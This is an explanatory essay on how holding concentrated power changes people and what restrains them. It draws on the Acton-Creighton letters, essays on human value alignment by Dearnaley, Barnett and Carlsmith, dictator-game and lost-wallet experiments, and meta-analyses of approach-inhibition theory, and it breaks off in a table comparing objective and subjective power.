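# How people change when they hold concentrated power, and what has restrained them

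## What do power, checks and alignment mean when applied to people?

In a letter of 5 April 1887, now part of the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* (1887), the English historian Lord Acton told his colleague Mandell Creighton that "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." People usually quote the sentence to express an old suspicion that those who can do as they like with others end up treating them badly. Psychologists have tested this suspicion by giving volunteers a little power over one another, economists and political scientists have studied the records of politicians and dictators, and anthropologists have studied societies that had no rulers. They have also asked what restrained some powerful people. The answers matter to researchers on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) because a machine that faithfully does what its owner wants is only as safe as the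 owner, and because machines may come to do the work of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers have always needed.

Acton wrote his sentence in a quarrel about popes. Creighton, an Anglican priest and professor at Cambridge, had published two volumes on the history of the papacy that February. He also edited the *English Historical Review*, and he asked Acton, a Catholic and a Liberal, to review them there. The review was largely hostile, and the two men argued about it by letter. Acton objected to Creighton's leniency. The popes of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries had built a system of persecution with its own tribunal, officials and laws, yet Creighton had described the later medieval papacy as tolerant and enlightened. Creighton had also asked historians not to look down on people in authority from "our pinnacle of conscious rectitude". Just before the famous sentence,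 Acton answered that if historians presume anything about people in power, they should presume the worst, and do so more strongly as the power increases, because the law had never held such people to account.

Acton's statement about power began as a rule for judging the dead. It is weak evidence about what power does to people, because his examples (Elizabeth I, Calvin, Cromwell, Louis XIV and a dozen others) are all famous and he doesn't compare them with anyone else.

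### Power and checks

Acton distinguished influence from authority but defined neither. *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, by the psychologists Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003), defines power as a person's relative capacity to change the states of others by giving or withholding resources or through punishment. These resources can be money or a job, but also information or company. Power is relative because it depends on both parties. A landlord, for example, has less power over a tenant who can easily find another flat. Psych Safety's summary of the article for practitioners, which has the same title, lists such alternatives among the sources of power, alongside personal traits, formal roles and membership of a dominant group.

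Keltner and colleagues distinguish power from three things that often accompany it. Status is the respect that others grant a person after judging her qualities. A retired surgeon may have plenty of it without having power over anyone, whereas a blackmailer has only power. Authority is power that comes with an institutional role, so a judge has it but a gang leader does not, however much people fear him. Dominance is behaviour aimed at getting power, such as shouting in meetings, whether or not it succeeds. Research can easily confuse these. A study of bosses is a study of authority, and usually of status too, so it cannot show by itself how people are affected by the capacity to reward and punish alone.

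Keltner and colleagues define power as a capacity, so a person can have it without ever using it. A consular clerk who could lose a visa application has power over the applicant, even if the applicant never objects and the clerk never loses one. A later article, *A Reciprocal Influence Model of Social Power* (Keltner, Van Kleef and colleagues, 2008), also includes perception, meaning the capacity people believe they have and how free they feel to use it. People's sense of their power can differ from the power they actually have, as when a deposed ruler still feels powerful and keeps issuing orders.

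Acton worried about concentrated power, meaning power held by one person or a small group whom few others can refuse, overrule or remove. Most power is not concentrated in this way. A head teacher can expel a pupil, but the parents can choose another school, and the governors can reverse the decision or dismiss her.

The governors are a check on the head teacher. A check is anything that stops people from abusing power or makes them worse off if they do, whether a law, a rival, a strike or a coup (the illegal removal of a ruler by soldiers or members of the governing elite). A check need not be lawful or well meant. A general who plots against a dictator because he wants power for himself still gives the dictator a reason to be careful. Some checks are far older than any constitution. In the 2008 article, Keltner and colleagues describe how subordinates restrain powerful members of a group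 by forming alliances against them, keeping track of their reputations and gossiping. They also count a person's own modest sense of power as a constraint, but that is a different kind of restraint, because unlike gossip it has no effect on immodest people. Creighton was describing checks when he told Acton that for men in power there is generally "a point fixed below which they cannot sink with impunity".

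### What "aligned" can mean for a person

Checks work on people of any character, while alignment is about how people act when the checks are gone. The word comes from AI research, where its meaning is disputed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a common definition, in which alignment means making an AI's goals, values and behaviour consistent with what its creators or operators intend. Scientists do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, so much research uses a narrower definition that only requires the AI to behave as intended. According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), researchers often disagree about what they are trying to align, as well as what they want to align it with.

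Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes an agent that does what its user instructs from one that does what the user intends. The same distinction applies to human employees, since an assistant who follows a badly worded order to the letter is obeying but not helping. Gabriel also warns that people's intentions may be faulty even when they express them clearly.

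When applied to people rather than machines, alignment can mean acting sincerely on one's own values. A persecutor can meet this standard. Creighton defended the men who "conscientiously thought heresy a crime" on the ground that they might have made an intellectual mistake but not a moral one. Such an inquisitor's sincerity does not protect the people he persecutes. Creighton partly saw this. He wrote that a clear and definite ideal of society seemed to him dangerous to those who have one, and he gave the medieval Church and its Inquisition as the example.

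"Aligned" can also mean that a person does what a principal wants. The principal is whoever she acts for, such as an employer, a client or a king. This is the meaning closest to ordinary AI usage. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) notes its weakness for machines, which is that the principal may intend something harmful or unethical. The same is true for people. Acton mentions a report that William III ordered his minister for Scotland to wipe out a clan, and a minister who carried out such an order would have been aligned with the king. Loyalty may also rest on a bargain. A minister who obeys for his salary and a minister who shares the king's aims look the same until somebody else offers a better salary. This meaning is hardest to apply to the people at the very top. An elected president can at least be said to act for the voters, but it is hard to name the principal of an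 absolute monarch.

In the remaining sense, a person is aligned if she acts for the welfare of everyone her conduct affects, even when nothing compels her to. AI researchers have been moving towards a version of this meaning. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that the field has tended to align systems with a single operator, and contrasts this with a richer ideal of "social value alignment". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user's well-being or other people's too. This is the only sense in which it is worth asking whether ordinary human values are aligned, since nearly everyone is sincere some of the time and nearly everyone obeys somebody. The definition does not settle disagreements about what welfare is or how to weigh one person's against another's. Those disagreements matter less for judging rulers than one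 might expect, because a ruler who starves a province to pay for a palace fails on almost any account of welfare.

The words "even when nothing compels her to" matter most because, under strong checks, an official who cares about the public and one who fears prison may behave identically for thirty years.

### Four explanations for bad conduct

If powerful people do behave worse than others, one explanation is that power changes their values. Someone who cared about other people stops caring once they need her and she no longer needs them. This is corruption in Acton's sense. Approach-inhibition theory, which Keltner and colleagues set out in the 2003 article *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, offers a possible mechanism. According to the theory, power brings rewards and freedom, which turn people's attention to what they can get, while lack of power brings threats and constraint, which turn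 it to danger and other people's interests. One of the article's twelve propositions is that power makes people more inclined to see others as means to their own ends. That may not amount to a change in values, since a manager who has stopped noticing her staff's troubles might still care about them if somebody pointed them out.

Power may instead reveal values that people already had. People without power have to behave well, so their good conduct is poor evidence of what they want. *Power as Active Self* describes power as magnifying the "active self", the part of a person's self-knowledge that is in use at a given moment. This depends on passing emotions and the situation as well as lasting dispositions. On this account, a generous person should become more visibly generous with power, which is not what Acton would have predicted. Approach-inhibition theory is compatible with this idea,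 because it also proposes that power makes people's social behaviour more consistent. Sturm and Antonakis (2013) write in *Interpersonal Power* that holding power seems able to change people profoundly, and that it also frees them to express themselves.

Power may instead attract bad people, or the contest for it may favour them. The powerful would then differ from everyone else before taking office, which social scientists call a selection effect. Acton believed in such an effect, writing that "Great men are almost always bad men" even when they have influence and no authority, and he thought authority corrupted them further. But selection can also work in the opposite direction. Keltner and colleagues argue in the 2008 article that groups give power to people who advance the group's interests. They cite a study of student houses in which extraverted members of a fraternity and a sorority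 gained status among their housemates as the hierarchies formed. This is weak evidence about rulers, because extraverts are not necessarily kind and housemates can observe each other more closely than most people can observe a ruler.

Creighton's reply to Acton, dated 9 April, gives a fourth explanation, that holding on to power requires bad acts whatever the holder's values. Creighton wrote that the popes were men like himself, "sorely tempted by the possession of power, trammeled by holding a representative position", and that what powerful men do depends on the force behind them. He argued that Sixtus IV was following official routine when he approved the Spanish Inquisition, and that to refuse he would have had to announce a new principle of church jurisdiction. Creighton partly retracted this in the same letter, admitting that Sixtus probably "knew better". That admission matters because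 necessity is the excuse powerful people find most convenient. But the argument does not depend on Sixtus. Creighton recalled a dinner at which the politician John Bright said that if people knew what statesmen were like they would hang the lot, and he asked Acton whether hanging every statesman in Europe would mend matters. It would not if the office forces the conduct, because the next holders would do the same.

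### One official and four remedies

The explanations can be true together, and in any real government they probably are, but it still matters which of them accounts for most of the behavior. Suppose a woman runs the office that issues building permits in a large city. She had a spotless record as a junior clerk, but three years into the top post she takes money from builders and loses the files of those who do not pay.

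If power changed her, the city chose a good person and the job made her worse. Her successor will eventually change in the same way, however carefully the city chooses. The city should therefore shorten the term, rotate heads of office before they settle in, and make them justify their decisions to someone. Psych Safety's summary of the theory lists accountability among the conditions that limit the disinhibiting effect of power.

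If power only revealed what she was already like, her spotless record as a junior clerk meant very little, because a junior clerk has no favors worth a bribe. In that case, the city needs to learn more about people before it promotes them. It could give candidates small powers early and check without warning how they use them.

Perhaps she joined the department because she had heard how much its head can make by selling favours. Then the pool of applicants is the problem, and careful testing will mostly turn up more people like her. The city could recruit people who have not applied, draw the head by lot from the qualified staff, or write the permit rules so tightly that the head has no favours to sell.

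Now suppose that the mayor's party depends on the builders' money, and that any head who failed to collect it would be dismissed within a month. Even an honest woman chosen by lot would have to collect the money or leave. Solving this problem requires changing who can dismiss her and how the party is funded. A long, protected term would help a good deal here, but it would be the wrong remedy for an official whom power is slowly corrupting. Auditors will find nothing if the mayor appoints them, so audits are not a remedy for every case.

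### Evidence that could tell them apart

The permit chief's conduct gets worse after her promotion on every one of these accounts, so comparing officials before and after promotion cannot distinguish between them. Assigning power by lottery is more useful, because people receive it whether or not they wanted it. If the winners still treat others worse than the losers do, attraction cannot be the whole explanation. Psychologists can do this in a laboratory, with small stakes and for about an hour. To find out whether attraction plays any part, a researcher can compare people who seek office with similar people who do not, before any of them has held it.

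To tell whether power changes people or reveals what they were already like, researchers need a measure of their values from before they had power, preferably taken when they thought nobody was watching. If power reveals existing values, the early measure should predict who later abuses power, and the others should stay decent. If power changes people, even those who started with good values should get worse, and more so the longer they stay in power. Their conduct after leaving office also helps, because changed values should persist for a while, whereas acts that only the job required should stop when the job ends.

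Testing the claim that office requires bad acts means comparing how the same person behaves under different rules. If a ruler behaves much better soon after a change in what he must do to keep his post, a change in his values is unlikely to be the reason.

Such clean comparisons are seldom possible with rulers. Presidencies aren't assigned at random, and the traits we might attribute to power may be the ones that helped people gain it, a problem economists call endogeneity. Time in office makes this problem worse. If staying in power requires bad acts, people who refuse to commit them lose their posts, and a survey of rulers after twenty years will include mostly those who did not refuse. Readers could easily mistake that survey for proof that twenty years of power make people ruthless, even if none of the survivors had changed in office.

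## Are ordinary human values aligned with other people's welfare?

Rulers begin with ordinary human values, so judging how power changes them requires knowing what those values are. If most people would act for the welfare of others without being compelled to, a ruler's cruelty needs a special explanation, but otherwise opportunity alone may explain it.

### The argument from locks

*3. Uploading* (Roger Dearnaley, 2023) argues that ordinary human values are not aligned with other people's welfare. The essay is about copying a human mind onto a computer, which is not yet possible. Some contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, had assumed that humans must be aligned with human values because they have them. On that assumption, a copied mind would be safe even if it became far more capable than anyone else. Dearnaley calls the assumption "flat out, dangerously false".

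Dearnaley distinguishes having human desires from caring whether other people satisfy theirs. Two hungry men who want the last loaf in a shop quarrel because they have the same desire. He observes that treating another person's desires almost as one's own is unusual enough among humans to have a special name, love. As his main evidence, he says that Stalin did not serve the citizens of Russia and that almost no autocrats have been close to well aligned with their people's well-being. He adds that humans would not have developed law enforcement or locks if they were aligned with each other.

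The autocrats are weak evidence about everybody else, as Dearnaley half concedes when he calls them "possibly a biased sample". Locks are weak evidence too, because a street of two hundred households needs them even if only one resident steals. Dearnaley also remarks that the police in most places solve shockingly few crimes short of murder, which he takes to show that people are hard to control even with laws. But where the police seldom catch thieves and most people still do not steal, fear of the police cannot be the main reason they refrain, although fear of the neighbours might be.

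Dearnaley requires an aligned agent to have no self-interested desires. It should want to survive only so that it can go on helping, and its one final goal should be whatever is best for all the people it serves. He describes such an agent as "more like an angel" and grants that even extremely good parents fall short of this standard.

By that standard, the conclusion follows without evidence from Stalin, the locks or anything else. A nurse who spends forty years caring for strangers is not aligned if she looks forward to her holidays, and neither is any animal that gets hungry. Because everyone fails this test, it can't distinguish the nurse from Stalin, so it is seriously flawed as a way to decide who should govern.

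The standard makes more sense for Dearnaley's question of whom one could trust with abilities far beyond everyone else's. The nurse's wish for a holiday does her patients little harm, because she can do little to get it. If she could persuade anybody of anything, she might satisfy every small preference even when doing so hurt other people. Even then, total selflessness seems to be more than safety requires. A ruler who wanted one palace, and left everyone in peace once he had it, would fail Dearnaley's test but still be tolerable to live under. Dearnaley replies that dictators also want security, admiration and the ability to make people behave as they think proper, and that these desires interfere with other people's lives. He adds that dictators almost never retire, because they have made too many enemies to give up power safely. It is harder to say whether a ruler with no enemies left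 to fear would also refuse to retire.

Ordinary decency is a weaker standard, and it is more useful for comparing people because researchers can try to measure how many meet it. A decent person may put herself and her family first. But she does not seriously harm others for a small gain, she gives back what is not hers, and she helps a stranger when she can easily do so, whether or not anybody is watching. Dearnaley himself says that people generally have a conscience and some sense of fairness, apart from the few percent who are psychopaths. He therefore considers people not quite as badly misaligned as a paperclip maximizer, the stock example in AI safety of a machine that would use up everything, including people, to make as many paperclips as possible. But he still thinks people are very far from well aligned.

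### Selfish but not evil

In *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, Matthew Barnett (2023) reaches a similar view of people by looking at how they spend their money. He separates two aims that the phrase "aligned with human values" tends to blur. He uses "AI alignment" to mean getting AIs to try to do what people want, and "moral achievement" to mean reaching outcomes that are good from an impartial point of view, which counts everyone affected. He predicts that engineers could fully achieve the first aim without advancing the second, because people who own obedient machines will mostly use them to increase their own consumption.

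Barnett's evidence is a chart of American household spending in 2019, based on government figures. Households spent most of their money on housing, vehicles and other things for themselves, while voluntary gifts and charity made up 3.1 percent. Barnett points out that people today are many times richer than their ancestors and that the extra wealth has not made them saints. He also expects the market to favour self-interest. Employers want workers who serve them, so a worker who served all of humanity would have trouble finding a job. For the same reason, he thinks few customers would buy a machine that served all of humanity.

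Barnett does not offer the chart as a full measure of altruism. It leaves out, for example, the hours people spend looking after a sick parent. It also measures only how much people give, not whether they harm others. A family that donates 3 percent of its budget has not robbed anybody, and it may meet ordinary standards of decency.

His example of meat is more troubling, because it involves doing harm. Most people are happy to eat meat, though many admit privately that they dislike causing animals to suffer. Barnett concludes that most humans are not evil, but that when their selfish preferences conflict with their altruistic ones in any way that matters, the selfish ones usually win, even when great suffering results. Farm animals cannot refuse, bargain or remove the farmer, so farmers have more concentrated power over them than almost anyone has over another person. This doesn't show that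 people would treat human subjects the same way, since many of them believe that an animal's pain matters less than a person's. But slave owners held a comparable belief about slaves, so the distinction between animals and people is not much of a safeguard.

Barnett thinks technology may one day let people avoid causing suffering with little sacrifice, and their mild altruism would then be enough to make them do so. He objects only to assuming that this will happen, and does not predict that the future will be cruel.

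### When slightly different values are not close enough

Dearnaley and Barnett are mainly worried about selfishness. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, describes a problem that could remain even if nobody were selfish. He starts from an argument about machines by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky believes that human value is fragile, so a future shaped by almost all of our values might still be worthless. A machine that had every human value except the dislike of boredom might spend eternity replaying a single excellent experience. In a later essay, *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith defines fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead to importantly different outcomes under extreme optimization. An extreme optimizer searches an enormous range of options very thoroughly for the one that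 scores highest on some goal.

The reasoning behind fragility can be put in simple notation. Let U be how good an outcome really is, and let V be a slightly wrong version of U. Among the outcomes that people ordinarily choose between, U and V rise and fall together, so someone who picks a high V usually gets a high U as well. An extreme optimizer looks through a vastly larger set of outcomes for the one with the highest V of all. If the correlation breaks down in that larger set, knowing that an outcome has the highest V says nothing about its U. The best estimate of U is then just the average over the whole set:

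E[U | V is at its maximum] = E[U]

The average possible arrangement of matter is worth little to anybody, so the result is close to worthless. Writers on AI call this effect extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Sweetness, for example, is a fair guide to nourishment among wild fruits, but the sweetest thing a factory can make contains no nourishment beyond sugar, and perhaps none at all. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down.

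The argument is not specific to machines, and it sets no minimum on how far V must differ from U, so V could just as well stand for another human's values. Human values do differ. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a future of one perfect experience repeated forever, or a life inside a machine that simulates happiness, both of which Yudkowsky gives as examples of futures without value. Carlsmith also compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. The two would make almost the same choices in an ordinary week, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarian would empty it.

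Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the strong and convenient hypothesis that people would come to agree if they thought about their values for long enough. An engineer who is wrong about bridges is corrected when the bridge falls down, but no such event corrects someone's final values. Two people could therefore each remove every inconsistency from their values and end up further apart than they began. Partiality makes agreement harder still, because even when Bob and Sally want the same good things, Bob wants them for himself and Sally wants them for herself.

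If a future ruler's values have to be exactly right, then most people are paperclip maximizers from one another's point of view. Carlsmith argues that a person who accepted all the premises should trust nobody but herself with the future. She should not even trust herself next year, since a book or a love affair might have changed her slightly by then. He does not hold this view, but wants to show where the premises lead when nobody qualifies them. He thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than a paperclip maximizer would.

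The argument can be qualified in several ways. Carlsmith cites Katja Grace, who also writes on AI risk and compares values to faces. A face without a nose doesn't look like a face, but computer programs that learn to imitate photographs of faces hardly ever leave out the nose. People who grow up among other people may likewise differ in many small ways and still share the essentials. A reader of the essay suggested that one person's values may also refer to another's. A father who wants his daughter to get what she wants does not need to share her taste in music, and pursuing his goal harder only makes him more attentive to hers. It is unclear how many people care about strangers in this way, and whether they would still do so if they answered to nobody. Finally, the argument concerns agents with perfectly consistent goals who rearrange the universe to suit them. No human ruler has been anything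 like that, so the argument is little help in understanding Stalin, who did not harm people through a subtle error about what happiness is.

Another reader objected that if it is bad for a person when others who don't share her values gain power, then every birth is bad for her, because each newcomer reduces her share of control over the world. Yet hardly anyone would expect to live better among 800 million people than among 8 billion. A larger population brings more trade and invention, which raise incomes, so each person can end up with more of what she wants even as her share of the total shrinks. Similarly, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett would grant AIs with values unlike his own some control of the future, just as he would grant some to human children who do not share his exact values.

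The objection succeeds against the view that different values are dangerous in themselves, but it doesn't apply to the case Carlsmith imagined, in which one agent gets everything. The newborn children in Barnett's example get only some control. The two cases suggest that people with different values can live well together as long as none of them has most of the power. Carlsmith's own conclusion is similar. He thinks the problem is partly one of the balance of power, and he writes that our present way of living together "involves a heavy dose of not having to find out" what others would do as dictators. He adds that a balance is not enough, since a world divided among many powerful agents would still go badly if none of them cared about anyone else.

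Readers of the essay also disagreed about how much people care about others. One, following Adam Smith, thought that trade and law are enough to make selfish people useful to each other, as when a baker sells bread to earn a living. His opponent answered that trade would collapse if most people lied and stole whenever they felt sure of getting away with it.

### What people do with small sums

Economists study this question with the dictator game, in which one person receives some money, often about ten dollars, and decides how much of it to give to a stranger, who has to accept the decision. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of more than a hundred such experiments from the previous 25 years. On average, people gave away about 28 percent of the money, even though the stranger could not reward or punish them. About 36 percent gave nothing, 17 percent gave exactly half, and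 5 percent gave everything.

These figures depend on how the experimenters ran the game. Grech and colleagues (2022) reviewed the experiments in Engel's study and found three different procedures under the same name. In the standard version, half of the participants are dictators and half are recipients. In another, everyone gives and receives at the same time. In the third, everyone decides as a dictator, but the experimenters carry out only half of the decisions. How much people gave varied with the procedure, which has probably distorted earlier comparisons between studies.

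Giving also depends on what else a dictator is free to do. In the standard game the meanest option is to give nothing, but some experimenters have also let dictators take money from the recipient. Engel reported no statistically significant effect of that change. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) rechecked Engel's analysis and found its other results robust, but they found that people gave significantly less when they could also take. Some of the generosity in the standard game may therefore be reluctance to choose the meanest option. *Preferences, Property Rights, and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, by Hoffman and colleagues (1994), reports that roughly two thirds of dictators gave nothing when nobody, including the experimenters, could find out who had given what.

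Other people would rather not face the choice. In *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me*, Dana and colleagues (2006) had participants decide how to divide ten dollars with a recipient, then offered to let them leave with nine dollars without the recipient ever learning about the game. About a third of them left. A purely selfish person would have stayed and kept all ten dollars, and a generous one would have stayed and shared. The people who left seem to have paid a dollar to avoid disappointing someone. Almost nobody paid to leave when the recipient would not have learned about the game either way. This matters for judging powerful people, because they often have someone to keep petitioners away.

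People sometimes destroy what others have. *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior* combines 346 results from experiments that let participants do this, and on average they did so in 29 percent of decisions. The average was 18 percent in the Americas and 34 percent in Europe. Spite is clearly not confined to a few psychopaths, although results differed so much between experiments that the overall average is a poor guide to any particular situation.

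All of these participants knew they were in an experiment, but *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) tested people who did not. Research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. They gave each wallet to an employee at the counter of a bank, theatre, post office, hotel or public office such as a police station, said they had found it in the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and left. The wallets were transparent card cases containing a grocery list, a key and three business cards with the supposed owner's name and email address. Some also contained local currency worth $13.45. The researchers waited a hundred days to see who would email the owner.

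Employees reported 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with money. Money raised the reporting rate in 38 of the 40 countries and did not significantly lower it in any. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets with $94.15. Across those three countries combined, employees reported 46 percent of the wallets without money, 61 percent of those with the smaller sum and 72 percent of those with the larger one. But when 299 members of the public were asked to predict the American results, they guessed on average that reporting would fall from 73 percent for a wallet without money to 55 percent for one with $94.15. A sample of 279 leading academic economists expected a smaller fall, from 69 to 66 percent.

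Fear of punishment does not seem to explain the pattern. The effect of money was much the same with or without witnesses or security cameras, and American states with different laws on lost property did not differ meaningfully either. The wallets the researchers collected still held more than 98 percent of the money, so employees were not returning them and pocketing the cash. Cohn and colleagues instead propose that people care about the owner and dislike seeing themselves as thieves. To test the first motive, they left the key out of some wallets, because a key is useful only to its owner. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key. In surveys about the second motive, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money, while the key made no reliable difference.

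Cohn said in a University of Zurich statement that "we mistakenly assume that our fellow human beings are selfish". That goes a little beyond the evidence. Employees never sent an email about half of the wallets containing $13.45, though some may have forgotten the wallet rather than stolen it. The assistants handed the wallets to people at work, whose jobs often include dealing with lost property, and Scientific American noted that the study does not show what passers-by do with wallets they find in the street. The average reporting rate also ranged from 14 to 76 percent across countries, so a single figure for human honesty would be misleading. National wealth explained only part of that range. Countries with more inclusive political institutions tended to have higher rates, but the study does not show whether those institutions make people more honest or are themselves a product of people's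 honesty.

The wallet and game experiments count against the idea that only fear makes people behave well, because many people give up money or take some trouble for a stranger who can never repay them. The experiments are equally hard to reconcile with Dearnaley's angel, who would have no reason to keep the larger share.

But the largest sum in the wallets was less than a hundred dollars, and returning it took an employee one email. A ruler may have to choose between sparing an opponent and keeping his office, and we can't infer his choice from what he would do with ten dollars. The dislike of feeling like a thief may also restrain rulers only weakly. A ruler who seizes a newspaper can call it a matter of national security and have an official sign the order, while an employee who keeps a stranger's cash has no such respectable excuse. Great power may also reveal desires that people would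 never act on for a small sum.

Average values also matter less when power is concentrated. Suppose that nine people in ten would govern fairly even if nobody could stop them. A town with this mix of people can cope with the others by locking its doors and arresting them when they steal. If a kingdom chose its kings by lot from the same town, about one king in ten would be unfair, and he would command the police who would otherwise arrest him.

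## Does having power change how people feel, think and treat others?

A king chosen by lot might be one of the nine in ten people who are fair, and still become unfair once he had power. Psychologists have mostly studied this possibility through approach-inhibition theory, which proposes a way that power could change people's behavior soon after they get it.

### From power to behaviour

The theory starts from people's circumstances rather than their characters. Keltner and colleagues argue that having power brings rewards and freedom, which activate the approach system, while lacking power brings threats and constraints, which activate the inhibition system. Psychologists had already proposed both systems to explain motivation in general. The approach system moves people towards things they want. The inhibition system, according to Guinote (2017) in *How Power Affects People*, interrupts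 what people are doing, makes them watchful and produces unpleasant feelings.

Suppose a hospital promotes a nurse to run her ward. Before the promotion, she watched for signs that the ward manager was annoyed. Now that she writes the rota and approves holidays, she notices opportunities instead, such as the chance to drop a procedure she has always disliked. She should also feel more pride and enthusiasm, and less anxiety. Her thinking should become quicker and less careful, because she no longer has to work out what the ward manager wants, and misjudging a nurse does her little harm, so she can rely on first impressions.

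These changes make her less inhibited, so she acts on more of her impulses. She may tell a senior surgeon to wash his hands, or give herself every Christmas off. The theory allows for both, but its claim that powerful people see others more as means to their own ends gives some reason to expect the second.

Other theories explain parts of the same behaviour differently. Guinote describes Fiske's proposal that powerful people pay less attention to subordinates because they are busy, do not depend on them, or have dominant personalities and do not want to look. Smith and Trope argued that power makes people feel distant from others, so they think in abstractions and miss details. Guinote keeps the approach system but thinks power mainly makes people pursue their goals harder. In her view, these goals usually come from the job, the person's character or the task at hand, rather than from a desire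 for pleasures such as food and sex. If she is right, a ruler with a plan for society would pursue that plan rather than settle for personal luxury.

### How experimenters create power

To find out whether power causes any of this, researchers have to give it to people at random, and some do so by assigning roles. In one design that Guinote describes, managers receive fixed pay, while their subordinates' pay depends on how the managers rate their work. In another, Fiske and Dépret asked participants to judge applicants for internships. They told one group that its opinions would count for 30 percent of the final decision, and the other that its opinions would not count. Roles like these can give participants a little real control over somebody, but participants may also act the way they think bosses behave.

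Economic games give one player power by letting them decide how to divide a sum of money. In the ultimatum game, the recipient can refuse the offer, leaving both players with nothing, while in the dictator game the recipient has to accept it. Comparing the two games shows how people behave when they no longer need the other person's consent. It does not show whether their feelings or values have changed, because even a selfish player would make a decent offer in the ultimatum game to avoid a refusal.

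Priming, the most common method, tests the effects of thinking about power rather than having it. Usually, some participants spend a few minutes writing about a time when they had power over someone, while others write about a time when someone had power over them. Some experimenters instead ask people to imagine being a boss, complete word puzzles with answers such as "controlling", or adopt an expansive posture. Remembering being in charge may also put participants in a good mood, and if they then behave more boldly, the mood may be the reason.

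Feenstra, Oedzes and colleagues (2022), in *Rival or comrade?*, reviewed 339 studies of how power affects people's treatment of others. Experimenters created power in 82.3 percent of the studies and measured power that people already had in only 16.5 percent. Some of that smaller group used questionnaires that asked people how powerful they felt. Most of what psychologists know about power and the treatment of others therefore comes from people who had power only during a study.

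### What the pooled studies found

The largest test of the theory is *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis by Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues. It pools 1,712 effect sizes from earlier studies, covering 813 samples and 269,534 participants. The results support the theory well. People with more power paid more attention to rewards, felt better, thought more automatically and acted more freely. These associations were larger than those between low power and inhibition, so having power seems to encourage action more than lacking it encourages caution.

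Sabey and colleagues also tested what connects power to behaviour. Power was related to behaviour through attention and thought, but mostly through emotion. Sabey, who teaches at the W. P. Carey School of Business, says in the school's *Why power makes people bolder* that researchers had commonly treated power as a matter of thinking. The powerful people in the studies reported more pride, happiness and gratitude, and the powerless more fear, nervousness and distress. If emotion is the main link, a ruler who reasons as well as ever may still act more rashly because he feels better. However, such statistical links can't fully establish what causes what, since a success at work can make someone both happier and bolder.

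The bolder behaviour was both good and bad. According to the W. P. Carey School of Business, people with power were more likely to help others and speak up, but the research also linked power to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. Sabey compares power to caffeine because he thinks power strengthens a person's existing tendencies.

*The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) pooled 261 results from studies published between 2003 and 2023. After correction for measurement error, the average correlation between power and approach behaviour was 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Power therefore accounted for about 4 percent of the differences in behaviour between people (0.20 squared). The correlation was almost the same for harmless approach behaviour, such as offering suggestions or taking initiative (0.21), as for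 harmful kinds, such as cheating, aggression and corruption (0.19). The results varied widely, and in some settings the relation may be slightly negative.

Sabey's finding about helping seems to conflict with a 2024 meta-analysis by Zhu, He and Sun. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* pooled 106 results from experiments in which 14,871 people briefly felt powerful or powerless and then had a chance to help, donate, cooperate or forgive. On average, the powerful group scored 0.08 standard deviations lower on these behaviors than the powerless group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval ran from −0.26 to 0.11, which is consistent with a small effect in either direction but not a large one.

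The conflict may be smaller than it looks because Zhu and colleagues counted only experiments that made people feel powerful temporarily, and left out studies of people's lasting sense of power. In ordinary life, power and helping may be associated because senior people have more to give, or because, as Keltner and colleagues argued, groups promote helpful members. Neither explanation applies when an experimenter randomly chooses who will feel powerful.

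The results behind the average also varied widely between experiments. When other people could see what participants did, the powerful behaved better than the powerless by 0.75 standard deviations, close to the conventional threshold for a large effect. When nobody could see, they behaved worse by 0.37, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. Zhu and colleagues describe work by Yao and colleagues in which people who felt powerful gave more to charity than people who felt powerless when the charity published donors' names, and less when it did not. Powerful people also responded more generously than powerless people when an appeal stressed what the giver would gain (0.72), but not when it stressed the good of others (−0.07).

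These comparisons rest on few results. Only 10 of the 106 measured clearly visible behaviour and 13 clearly hidden behaviour, and all of them came from samples that Zhu and colleagues classed as Eastern. Some results also appear to be counted twice, because four of the ten visible ones come from a thesis and an article whose experiments have identical group sizes and proportions of women. The other six all point in the same direction, so the finding does not depend on those four. More worryingly, more than a dozen estimates in the paper's list of individual results lie outside their own confidence intervals. One experiment has an estimate of −0.88 and an interval from 0.62 to 1.14, so at least one of them must be wrong. If some of the signs are wrong, the true average could differ from −0.08.

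### Feeling powerful and holding a position

Wei and Jiao separate two things that most experiments on power combine. Objective power comes from a position, such as a chief executive's, while subjective power is a person's belief that she can influence others. The correlation between them was only 0.42, so many people in high positions do not feel especially powerful. The two kinds of power were also related differently to behaviour:

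| Kind of power | Correlation with approach behaviour | Correlation with inhibition behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Objective (position) | 0.09 (39 samples) | 0.09 (5 samples) |
| Subjective (feeling) | 0.23 (154 samples) | −0.16 (63 samples) |

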